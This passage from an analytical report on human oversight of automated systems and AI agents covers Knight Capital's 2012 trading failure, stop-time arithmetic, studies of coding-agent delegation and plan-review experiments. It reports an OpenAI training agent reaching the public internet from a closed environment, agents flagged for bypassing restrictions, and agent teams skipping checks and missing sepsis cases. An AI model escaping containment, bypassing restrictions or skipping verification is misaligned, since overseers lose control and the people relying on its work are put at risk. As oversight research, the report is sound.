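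In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. Orders with the flag would activate the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

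The first signs of this came at about 8:01 am, when an internal system began sending a group of staff emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before trading began at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

The old function then sent out millions of orders in response to 212 customer orders. The result was 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 19,000 for each customer order. When the market opened, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to an unfilled order. The account also held positions from other sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from.

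Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders with the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too. If Knight spread these orders evenly across the servers, the repair increased the share that reached Power Peg from one in eight to all of them.

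When the orders stopped, Knight had unintended holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 other stocks that it would have to buy back.

### The failure by control layer

The SEC did not use the extended control model, so the following table is an interpretation. It treats Knight's staff and software as one joint cognitive system whose task was to fill customers' orders.

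| Event | Layer | How control lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Knight moves Power Peg's counter in 2005 | Tracking | The loop loses the feedback that would end it |
| A technician misses the eighth server | Regulating | Knight carries out only part of its plan |
| Nobody checks the installation | Monitoring | Nobody compares the servers with the plan |
| The system sends 97 emails | Monitoring | The warning reaches people who do not normally read such messages |
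| Senior staff see the position growing | Monitoring | They notice the deviation but cannot identify its source |
| The team removes the new code | Regulating | The correction rests on a false picture of the servers |
| The router stays connected | Targeting | Nobody promptly puts limiting the loss ahead of filling orders |

On flight 214, an automatic loop stopped and the crew did not notice. At Knight, a loop could not stop because the part of the order system that had recorded the customers' orders as complete did not pass this information to the router.

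The staff who could have intervened also had poor information. Their main risk display sent no alerts and did not show each account's limits, so they could recognise a breach only if they already knew the limit. The display also fell behind during heavy trading, when they most needed it to be accurate. Before the market opened, colleagues had already received the emails that named the faulty function.

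Undoing the most recent change is a common habit in software work, and it often succeeds. The repair is easy to criticise in hindsight, but a team that knew only that the router had new code and was misbehaving would naturally suspect that code. Choosing an action from habit is typical of the opportunistic mode, but the SEC's order contains too little about the team's thinking to establish which control mode the team was in.

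The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. This seems to have been the most important missing procedure once the orders had started, because staff could have disconnected the router without knowing what was wrong with it.

Knight also had a warning the year before. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight tightened the controls on that system but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

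### How speed turns delay into harm

The SEC wrote that the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". A simple formula shows why. If a system takes harmful actions at a steady rate, the harm grows until the actions stop:

**harm before a stop = rate of harmful actions × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)**

The time to detect runs from the first harmful action until a person notices a problem or a monitor flags one. The time to decide runs from then until somebody orders a stop, and the time to stop runs from the order until the actions end.

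Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 89,000 a minute. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of delay. Neither rate was necessarily constant, because the failed repair probably sped up the trading and the loss also depended on share prices. The SEC does not say how much of the 45 minutes was spent detecting the problem, deciding what to do and stopping the trades. But senior staff noticed the growing position when the market opened, so most of the delay probably came from working out what was happening and what to do about it.

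A clerk who entered one wrong trade every ten seconds would have made only 270 in the same 45 minutes. Even if Knight's supervisors had reacted just as slowly, the firm would have survived with a minor loss.

The formula also gives a deadline. The harm a firm can tolerate, divided by the rate of harmful actions, is the longest it can take to detect, decide and stop. If Knight could have tolerated 1,000 wrong trades, its deadline was about 0.7 seconds. A tempo mismatch exists whenever the people in charge need longer than the deadline. No training would enable a person to respond that quickly, so engineers must set limits on such a fast process in advance, as with the fuel injection in Manheim and Homewood's example.

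This rough model treats all harmful actions as equally bad, which is often false. An agent that deletes the only copy of a company's records does all the harm in one action, and stopping it afterwards doesn't help. The formula also doesn't explain why the harmful actions began. At Knight, they began because of two ordinary failures, an incomplete installation and untested old code. A second technician's check might have prevented the episode.

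### What each remedy changes

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to merge duplicate customer records, and the agent wrongly merges 20 pairs of records a minute. The supervisor is doing other work and notices after 30 minutes. Deciding what to do takes another 8 minutes, and stopping the agent takes 2. The agent makes 20 × 40 = 800 wrong merges. The table shows how various remedies would change this invented example:

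| Remedy | Wrong merges per minute | Minutes to detect | Minutes to decide | Minutes to stop | Total wrong merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | 8 | 2 | 800 |
| Instant stop button | 20 | 30 | 8 | 0 | 760 |
| Rule to stop first and investigate later | 20 | 30 | 1 | 2 | 660 |
| Agent works at half speed | 10 | 30 | 8 | 2 | 400 |
| Alarm after 5 minutes | 20 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 300 |
| Alarm after 5 minutes that halts the agent | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
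| Limit of 50 merges before a review | 20 | Any | Any | Any | At most 50 before the review |

The instant stop button prevents only 5% of the wrong merges, because stopping took 2 of the 40 minutes. It would prevent a much larger share if the alarm had already shortened detection.

An alarm speeds up detection only if it reaches somebody who will act on it. Knight's emails were early enough to prevent the loss, but they didn't speed up detection. Monitoring AI agents can also take a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which simple detectors run continuously and pass suspicious activity to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that the system used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored.

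An automatic halt removes most of the time needed for deciding and stopping. Knight's router could have compared the orders it sent out with those it received, and halted when 212 customer orders produced thousands of trades each. But a false alarm would delay genuine customers' orders. One way to reduce such delays is to pause first and let a person decide afterwards whether to continue. OpenAI built a monitor that can pause an agent's session when the agent seems to be bypassing a restriction, so that the user can examine the session and let it continue. The review still takes time, but the agent does no harm while it is paused.

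A pre-set limit doesn't depend on anyone recognising the error. Knight had assigned a limit of $2 million to the account where the unwanted positions appeared. At the average rate they grew that day, the positions would have passed it in about a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The firm knew how to do this, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit and loss limits.

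If the supervisor approves the next batch without looking, a limit only postpones the harm. Limits also have to apply to the right quantity. A limit on the number of merges would not stop an agent from emailing the whole customer list to a stranger.

Slowing the agent reduces the rate of wrong merges, but the benefit may be smaller than the table suggests. In the table, the supervisor checks after 30 minutes regardless of the agent's speed. If the supervisor instead notices only because customers complain, and enough complaints arrive after 600 wrong merges, noticing takes 60 minutes at half speed instead of 30. With another 10 minutes for deciding and stopping, the agent makes 700 wrong merges, only slightly fewer than the 800 at full speed. Slowing an agent therefore helps most when someone checks it at regular intervals. It also delays the agent's correct work.

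### OpenAI's 35-second halt

In September 2026, OpenAI had to stop an agent that had reached the public internet from a closed training environment. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got through, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, so staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

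The delay was more than three times as long as Knight's. The agent seems to have done much less harm, because it was sending questions to an outside chatbot and not trading thousands of times a second. That is reassuring about this agent, but the delay is still a concern because another agent might have done something worse in the same time.

OpenAI has since introduced a faster way to stop its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers safeguards from training to public release, including a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system connects all the research jobs that run models, and that output also stops if the system itself fails.

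The 35 seconds are the last term in the formula, the time to stop. They don't include the time needed to notice a problem or decide that it is serious enough to interrupt the work.

OpenAI had already set targets for parts of the other two terms in August. It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system picking up concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. If each step takes the full 30 minutes, detecting and deciding take an hour, and the 35-second halt adds only about 1%. The total could be longer, because the activity may start some time before the monitoring system picks it up.

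The pause rule is good because it changes the default when people are unsure. Knight's staff kept the router connected while they investigated. Under OpenAI's rule, staff who are still uncertain after half an hour should pause the model. In September, the alert came well within the target, but if the rule applied to that alert, the run continued for about two hours after staff should have paused it.

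If staff wanted to stop the September run almost at once but had no quick way to do it, the new 35-second halt would have reduced the total from 162 minutes to about 16. If they spent most of those two and a half hours deciding, it would have saved very little time. An automatic stop that fails can also add to the delay if people assume it has worked and don't check.

Some of OpenAI's other changes reduce the need for a decision. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November document, a training job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Researchers also no longer need to include a stop function in their own programs for the halt to work. The 35-second delay comes from stored permissions that take time to expire, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. Removing the delay would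 make little difference to an incident that takes an hour to detect and assess, but it would help when detection is nearly instant and the halt is automatic.

Many agents working at once can do a lot in 35 seconds. According to the same report, OpenAI used 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem. If each agent took one action every ten seconds, a hypothetical but modest rate, they would take 35,000 actions between the halt order and the stop. Some of a model's earlier commands, such as a program that copies files, might also keep running after its output is stopped.

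### Does speed matter if actions are reversible?

The formula counts the wrong thing when an agent's actions are easy to undo, as many are. If a coding agent badly rewrites 500 files in a separate copy of a project, the developer can delete the copy and lose only some time and the cost of running the agent. It makes little difference whether the agent took a minute or an hour. In such cases, letting the agent work quickly and checking the result is better than slowing it down.

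Knight's trades were also harder to reverse than they looked. The firm could sell shares it had bought by mistake, but it could not go back to the earlier prices, because its own trades had changed them. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%. Its loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion in positions it had accumulated. Other traders had meanwhile bought and sold at the distorted prices, some to their advantage and some not.

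Speed is therefore harmless only if someone undoes the result before anyone relies on it. Changes to the separate copy of the project meet this condition until the developer merges them into the live product. Merged customer records meet it only until the company bills the wrong person. Nobody can recall a message or a leaked password once someone has read it.

The actions must also be easy to undo. If the agent made 800 wrong merges among 10,000 correct ones, restoring yesterday's backup would erase the correct merges and any orders customers had placed since. Otherwise, someone would have to find the 800 by hand, which at two minutes each would take nearly 27 hours to repair 40 minutes of errors. Knight had a similar problem when its unwanted positions were mixed with other positions in the same account.

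Finally, somebody has to discover the error while it can still be undone. Discovery may take weeks if, for example, an agent has acted on someone else's website. A company that deletes its backups after 30 days can't use them to repair a mistake it finds after 40 days.

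## Coding and computer-use agents: who decides at each layer

At Knight Capital, people set the goals and the software only placed orders. An AI agent can also choose its own approach and judge when the work is finished, so a person's control over the upper layers may vary from one session to the next. Anthropic has published two large studies of how people divide this work with Claude Code. They do not use the extended control model, but they help show which layers people still control.

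### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect privacy, a language model, not the researchers, read the transcripts. It listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done) and execution decisions (such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). It also attributed each decision to the user or to Claude.

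On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, each consisting of a user's prompt and the work that followed it. The number of actions per prompt varied with who was deciding:

| Sessions | Actions per prompt |
|---|---|
| The user makes over 80% of execution decisions | About 8 |
| Average of all sessions | About 10 |
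| Claude makes over 80% of planning decisions | About 16 |

Even users who kept most of the execution decisions let the agent take about eight actions before they wrote again. They had probably made many of those decisions in advance, in a detailed prompt. Anthropic found that the agent averaged more than 100 actions per prompt in about 2% of sessions.

The model also rated each user's expertise at the task, as distinct from programming skill, on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to 12 actions and 3,200 words.

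Part of this gap arises because experts and novices bring different tasks. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value and several other factors, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over four steps, this compounds to about 40% more actions for experts than for novices, compared with 140% more in the raw figures. Some of the remaining gap may come from how expertise was rated. The model based its ratings partly on how precisely users framed their directions, and a precise prompt gives an agent more to do before it needs another.

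This delegation does not seem to worsen experts' results. Sessions rated intermediate or higher ended in verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novice sessions. Success counted as verified only when the model classified the user's goal as achieved and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests.

### How often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how long Claude Code works before it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell slightly.

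Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this share had passed 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic concluded that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. A user who sees a permission prompt can reject an action without interrupting, so a user without prompts has more need to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start. The 9% of turns with an interruption don't show whether anyone was watching during the rest.

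The approval figures are also out of date, because Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several plans. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about business customers, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The article apparently counts permission prompts as interruptions.

The agent can also stop to ask a question. In the February study, it did so more often than users interrupted it. It stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction.

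*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found the opposite pattern. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The two studies cover different users and months and may count questions differently, so it is unclear whether the agent has started to ask less.

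Baumann and colleagues' figure for later corrections seems more important. Users rejected the result, corrected it or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, about ten times as often as they interrupted the agent. In Hollnagel and Woods's terms, these developers relied mainly on feedback control, applied after the agent had stopped. This is a sensible way to supervise a 20-second turn, the median in this sample, but it is riskier for a 55-minute turn, the 99.9th percentile.

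GitHub's Copilot cloud agent separates work from review more formally. It works alone on a task, then submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that developers can discuss and merge into the project. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,581 of these pull requests from August to November 2025. The agent's first run had a median of 35 rounds of reasoning and action and lasted about 15 minutes.

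In 58% of cases, nobody asked the agent for further work, but developers never merged 38% of those pull requests and added their own code to many of the rest. Developers merged only about 22% of all the pull requests without either asking the agent for more work or making changes themselves.

Developers who asked for more usually did so once or twice. In one case, a developer asked for a new time limit in a named configuration file, but the agent edited a different file. The developer told it to undo the change, then pointed it to the right file. The goal and the plan had been clear from the beginning, but the agent made a mistake in carrying them out.

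### A coding task on the four layers

An invented task, in which a developer asks an agent to let customers download their invoices, shows how this division of work might look in the extended control model. The assignment of activities to layers is an interpretation. The speed on the regulating layer, about 25 seconds per round, is calculated from the Copilot medians, and the other speeds are rough assumptions.

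| Layer | What happens | Who does it | How fast | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Choosing the feature and its limits, such as that customers may see only their own invoices | Mostly the developer | Minutes at the start, and again when the request changes | Her own instructions |
| Monitoring | Choosing an approach, comparing the work with the request | Both | Every few minutes, or only at the end | A plan or summary that the agent wrote |
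| Regulating | Choosing files, writing code, running tests | Mostly the agent | About half a minute per round | Changed files and test results, if she opens them |
| Tracking | Correcting a mistyped file name or an edit that failed | The agent | Seconds | A line in a log |

Developers are more active at the targeting layer than readers may infer from the table. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarises a study by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions with the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers rarely specified the whole task at the start and refined their requests as they went. People who work this way need to see intermediate results to decide what they want, and an agent that runs for an hour gives them fewer chances to see those results.

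At the monitoring layer, the developer depends heavily on the agent's own account of its work. For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. The users doubted the agents' summaries because these listed actions without evidence that the agent had taken them. Most users reviewed the work only after it was finished, though some watched intermediate steps when a task was ambiguous or risky.

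The same users found it hard to make a small correction, because an early error could spread if they let the agent continue, and restarting it lost good work. Yan and colleagues built a tool that displays the agent's steps and lets the user restart from any of them. In the model's terms, a supervisor could then correct the regulating layer without starting again with a new plan.

### Filling in a form through screenshots and clicks

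A computer-use agent operates ordinary programs and websites through the screen. It works in the same loop as a coding agent, but its actions are clicks and typing, and each result comes back as a new screenshot.

Suppose an office manager asks such an agent to register four colleagues for a conference and spend no more than £2,000. All the speeds here are assumptions.

| Layer | What happens | Who does it | How fast | What the supervisor sees |
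|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Choosing the conference, the attendees and the spending limit | The office manager | Minutes, before the agent starts | Her own instructions |
| Monitoring | Keeping track of the pages completed and the total price | Mostly the agent | Once per page, perhaps every minute | Perhaps a short status message |
| Regulating | Filling in each field, choosing tickets, pressing "submit" | The agent | Several seconds per field | The form filling up |
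| Tracking | Clicking on the right field, checking that the text appeared | The agent | A few seconds per click | Every movement of the pointer |

The office manager can watch the lower layers more easily than the developer can, because anyone can follow an agent filling in a form, but this may not help her much. Suppose the tickets cost £450 each, and each comes with a preselected workshop for another £150. The agent can fill in every field correctly and still spend £2,400. To catch this, she has to compare the total with her limit. That comparison belongs to the monitoring layer, and the site may not show the total until the last page.

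The agent also works from screenshots, so if a pop-up window appears after one is taken, the click may land on the wrong button. The next screenshot will show what happened, but by then the program has already made the click.

The two tasks differ most in how they end. The developer can reject the new code before any customer uses it, but once the agent presses "submit", the organisers have the registration and perhaps the payment. A permission prompt just before that click, showing the names and the total price, would probably protect the office manager better than prompts for all the earlier clicks.

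No usage data of comparable size seem to exist for this kind of work. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's February study, which sampled nearly a million individual tool requests made by its customers' agents. Anthropic's model classified 0.8% of these as irreversible. If such actions were spread evenly, a chain of 100 requests would contain nearly one on average. The model also classified 73% of the requests as having some human involvement, which Anthropic considers an upper bound because the model sometimes detected involvement where there was none. About half of the requests concerned software engineering, so the sample is a weak guide to agents that fill in forms.

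### How well does the mapping hold?

Anthropic's percentages roughly fit a division in which people control the upper two layers and agents the lower two, but they can't confirm it, because the study has two categories where the model has four layers. "Planning" combines goals, which belong to targeting, with the choice of approach, which belongs to monitoring. If half of all planning decisions concerned goals and users made 95% of those, users could make 70% of planning decisions overall while making only 45% of the decisions about approach. The agent would then already be making most of the decisions about approach.

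Much of the monitoring layer consists of checking the work against the plan, which a count of decisions leaves out. For example, a user could make every planning decision in the first minute and never check the work after that.

The counts depend on a language model's reading of the transcript. Anthropic checked some of the model's other classifications against automatic records. For example, over 90% of the sessions it labelled as writing or changing code did contain code changes. But there is no such record of who made a decision. If the agent proposes an approach and the user types "yes", the decision could reasonably be attributed to either of them. The model may also miss choices that the agent made without mentioning them, which would understate the agent's share.

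The study leaves out sessions in which a person gives one command and the agent runs unattended, and agents built into other software. Anthropic says these uses make up a substantial share of activity. People probably make fewer decisions while these agents are running, although they may have set the goals and limits carefully beforehand.

The most serious gap for oversight is that the share of decisions a user makes doesn't show whether the user can correct the agent's decisions. Two developers may each make 20% of the execution decisions, but if one can review and reject every command before it runs and the other sees only the results the next morning, only the first can prevent a harmful action. A better measure would count, among the agent's decisions that the user later objected to, how many the user could still have changed before they had any effect.

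The extended control model also fits a single agent imperfectly. Hollnagel and colleagues insisted that the four loops run at the same time, but a single agent mostly alternates between them, because the same model chooses the approach, edits a file and corrects a typing error in successive requests. While correcting the typing error, it may not be comparing its work with the plan at all. If so, the supervisor may be the only one who can make that comparison continuously, which makes it more worrying that many supervisors look only at the end.

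### One person and several agents

A supervisor with several agents has less time to follow each one. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured how many agents people ran at once in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In the week before 11 June 2026, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one agent at a time. Among OpenAI's staff, 10.7% ran only one at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point.

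The median OpenAI employee's agents worked a combined 2.5 hours in a day. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours. Someone who supervised that work for eight hours straight would have less than seven minutes for each hour of it. At that rate, nobody can follow the regulating layer, and even keeping track of the plans would be difficult. Johnston and colleagues point out that OpenAI is unusual because its staff know the tools well and have no limits on their use.

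Vorwerck's article describes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. He once started an agent at 10 pm that worked until 5 am and left him three pull requests. His team uses overnight runs for tasks with a clear numerical measure of success, so that the agent can tell whether it is making progress. The agent's own checks replace some of the supervisor's work on the monitoring layer, provided the number measures what the team wants.

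Zhou and Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, take back control for riskier work. Zhou reads the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out, and Kunsman checks each action by hand when the agent works on live systems. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they are probably more successful and careful than most.

### Agents that coordinate other agents

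An agent can also hand parts of its task to other agents, as happened in 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. The person then instructs a coordinating agent, which plans the work, and other agents carry out the parts. Anthropic's two categories would attribute all of this work to Claude, although it spans at least three layers.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Meeting the 95% target meant catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which would cost an average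 of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up for a lower cost.

Either one agent did everything, or a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that could not message each other. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model. With each of the five models tested, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview (the most capable model), about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five or less for the other two.

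Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. With Mythos Preview, for example, the teams were less likely than the single agent to run the complete program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Across the five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. This doesn't prove that they caused it, because the researchers only observed the behaviours and did not assign them. The language model that coded the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support its codes with quotations.

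In the extended control model's terms, the manager did the planning part of the monitoring layer, and each coder regulated and tracked one piece of the program. Often, no agent did the rest of that layer's work, which was to check the state of the whole program. The team could therefore lack control of the program even when each coder controlled its own piece. Similarly, nobody at Knight Capital compared the eight servers with the installation plan.

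The researchers tried several remedies. They also repeated the experiment with a program that recommended news articles, where the agents had to trade readership against misinformation. The table shows the average improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points:

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
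| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the safety of the finished program and authorized to change any file. In the sepsis task, appointing a safety lead worked about as well as replacing the team with one agent. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible, and giving each permission to fix any part of the program, did not close the gap. Neither did having the coders review one another's work. Naming one agent therefore seems to have mattered more than giving permission to all of them.

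In the news task, the safety lead made almost no difference, which is a reason not to rely on a lead alone. Diffusion of responsibility also explained much less of the gap there. One likely reason is that the ordinary teams discovered harm in only about 7% of runs, compared with 27% in the sepsis task. The lead and the written specification together recovered about two thirds of the single agent's advantage.

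The 31.8-point gain may also reflect greater caution more than better work. A program that treats every patient catches every case of sepsis but is useless for deciding whom to treat, so a higher score is not always better. All the models were Anthropic's, and other companies' agents may behave differently in teams.

No people took part in these experiments, so they don't show whether a human supervisor would have noticed the missed patients. Noticing them from the manager agent's report would probably be difficult, because the report could describe all eight parts accurately and still omit a failure that appears only when the parts run together. A supervisor with time for only one check should probably run the complete program on real data, since the teams were more likely than single agents to skip this step.

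## Experiments with plan review: predicting what an agent will do

A supervisor who reads an agent's plan before the work starts can correct a mistake before it happens. This is feedforward control, so it depends on prediction. If one step is to find prices on a website, the supervisor needs some idea of how the agent searches and what the website contains. Without a model to predict such things, the supervisor can only wait to see what the agent does. Anything that yields these predictions counts as a model, even a belief as crude as that the agent seldom scrolls down a page.

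### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that good control requires a model. They argued that feedback always leaves some error, while a regulator that responds to the cause of a disturbance can in principle leave none. For example, a cow in icy air starts to warm itself when its skin senses the cold, before its blood cools.

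Their theorem concerns a system whose states occur with fixed probabilities. The state and the regulator's response together determine the outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by their entropy:

**H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)**

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and the entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state in the same way.

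To prove this, suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. If it used the response with the more common outcome more often, the distribution of outcomes would become more uneven and its entropy would fall, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to a state can therefore vary only in ways that don't affect the outcome, and a simpler regulator can do without that variation.

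A thermostat that heats a cold room, cools a hot one and leaves a mild one alone meets this standard if the room always ends up mild. Its three rules count as a "model" of the room, although nobody could use them to predict how fast the room will cool.

The proof therefore supports a much weaker claim than the paper's title makes. Conant and Ashby noted that a needlessly complex regulator can be just as successful without being a model. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth objects that the proof assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state, and that a regulator which merely copied the state would count as a model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) also describes the theorem's premises as very unlikely to hold in real settings. Low entropy doesn't guarantee success either, since a heating system that always leaves the room freezing has an entropy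 of zero.

Two later results repair the theorem in different ways. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they are part of the observer's interpretation.

Wentworth found conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator has to decide optimally, it receives information in stages and has reason to store as little of it as possible, and later information determines which of many problems it faces. It must then store exactly its updated probabilities for the state of the system. This is closer to the position of a supervisor, who reads a plan now and will later face questions she can't yet foresee. But no supervisor decides optimally, so the result doesn't prove that she needs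 a model of the agent. A better argument is that she can't act on a prediction without some way of making it.

### Predictability and directability

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) lists four requirements for people or machines that work together. They must agree to cooperate, be able to predict one another, be able to redirect one another when conditions or priorities change (directability), and maintain a shared understanding of the situation. Predictability matters because people can plan their own part only if they know roughly what the others will do.

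Two years earlier, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had named directability and observability as the basic requirements in *How to make automated systems team players*. They used "observability" to mean that users can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next.

Klein and colleagues point out that making an agent more adaptable may also make it less predictable. They recommend policies, which are explicit limits on an agent's behaviour that people can change while the agent is working. A policy makes the agent more predictable in the respects it covers, even if the rest of the agent's behaviour remains hard to predict. Both articles rely on general principles and earlier work on automation, so neither shows how well people predict an agent's behaviour when they can see its plan.

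### The plan-then-execute experiment

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this with 248 people recruited online. Each person worked with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation that involved no real money. The agent, which used the language model GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action.

The researchers assigned people to one of four groups. One group could edit the plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps. A second could approve, correct or replace each action during execution. A third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution.

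The table shows the researchers' rating of each original plan, where 5 means complete and correct. The trust column covers only the people who could not intervene and is calculated from the published trust scores.

| Task | Plan rating | Trusted the plan | Correct result: no involvement | Edited plan only | Checked actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | 2 | 89% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
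| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 87% | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Trust stayed between 79% and 94%, while the share of correct results ranged from 0% to 98%. These participants could hardly tell from a plan whether the agent would succeed.

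He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower. Trust was calibrated about 50% of the time on average in all four conditions, roughly what someone who trusted every plan would score. Taking part in the planning did not improve calibration. The measure is flawed because it compares trust with the plan's rating rather than with the outcome. In the Japan task, trusting the plan counted as calibrated even though the agent almost always failed.

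Editing helped in the currency task but slightly reduced the plans' average quality, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. It did the most harm in the alarm task, where the original plan was already correct. Checking actions during execution clearly helped only in the Japan task. The differences in average results were not statistically significant. People who took part also reported a higher mental workload and less confidence, but they were no better at telling which plans to doubt.

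The experiment can't separate the effects of risk and plan quality, because the three tasks that people in a pilot study considered riskier were also the three with flawed plans. The participants also had only a small bonus at stake, and GPT-3.5-turbo was far weaker than current models. Newer agents would fail less often, but they may also write more convincing plans, so it's unclear whether people would judge them more accurately.

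### How a plausible plan misleads

The currency task shows how a reader can miss an error in a plan. The user wanted two exchanges, and the plan mentioned both in a single main step. The agent took only one action per main step, so it made only one exchange. A reader who compared the plan with the request would find nothing missing. To spot the error, the reader also had to remember the one-action rule, which the tutorial had explained.

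People who could only check actions could not fix the missing exchange, even if they noticed it, because nobody could add a step once execution had begun. None of them got a correct result. In Klein and colleagues' terms, the agent was no longer directable in the way the task required.

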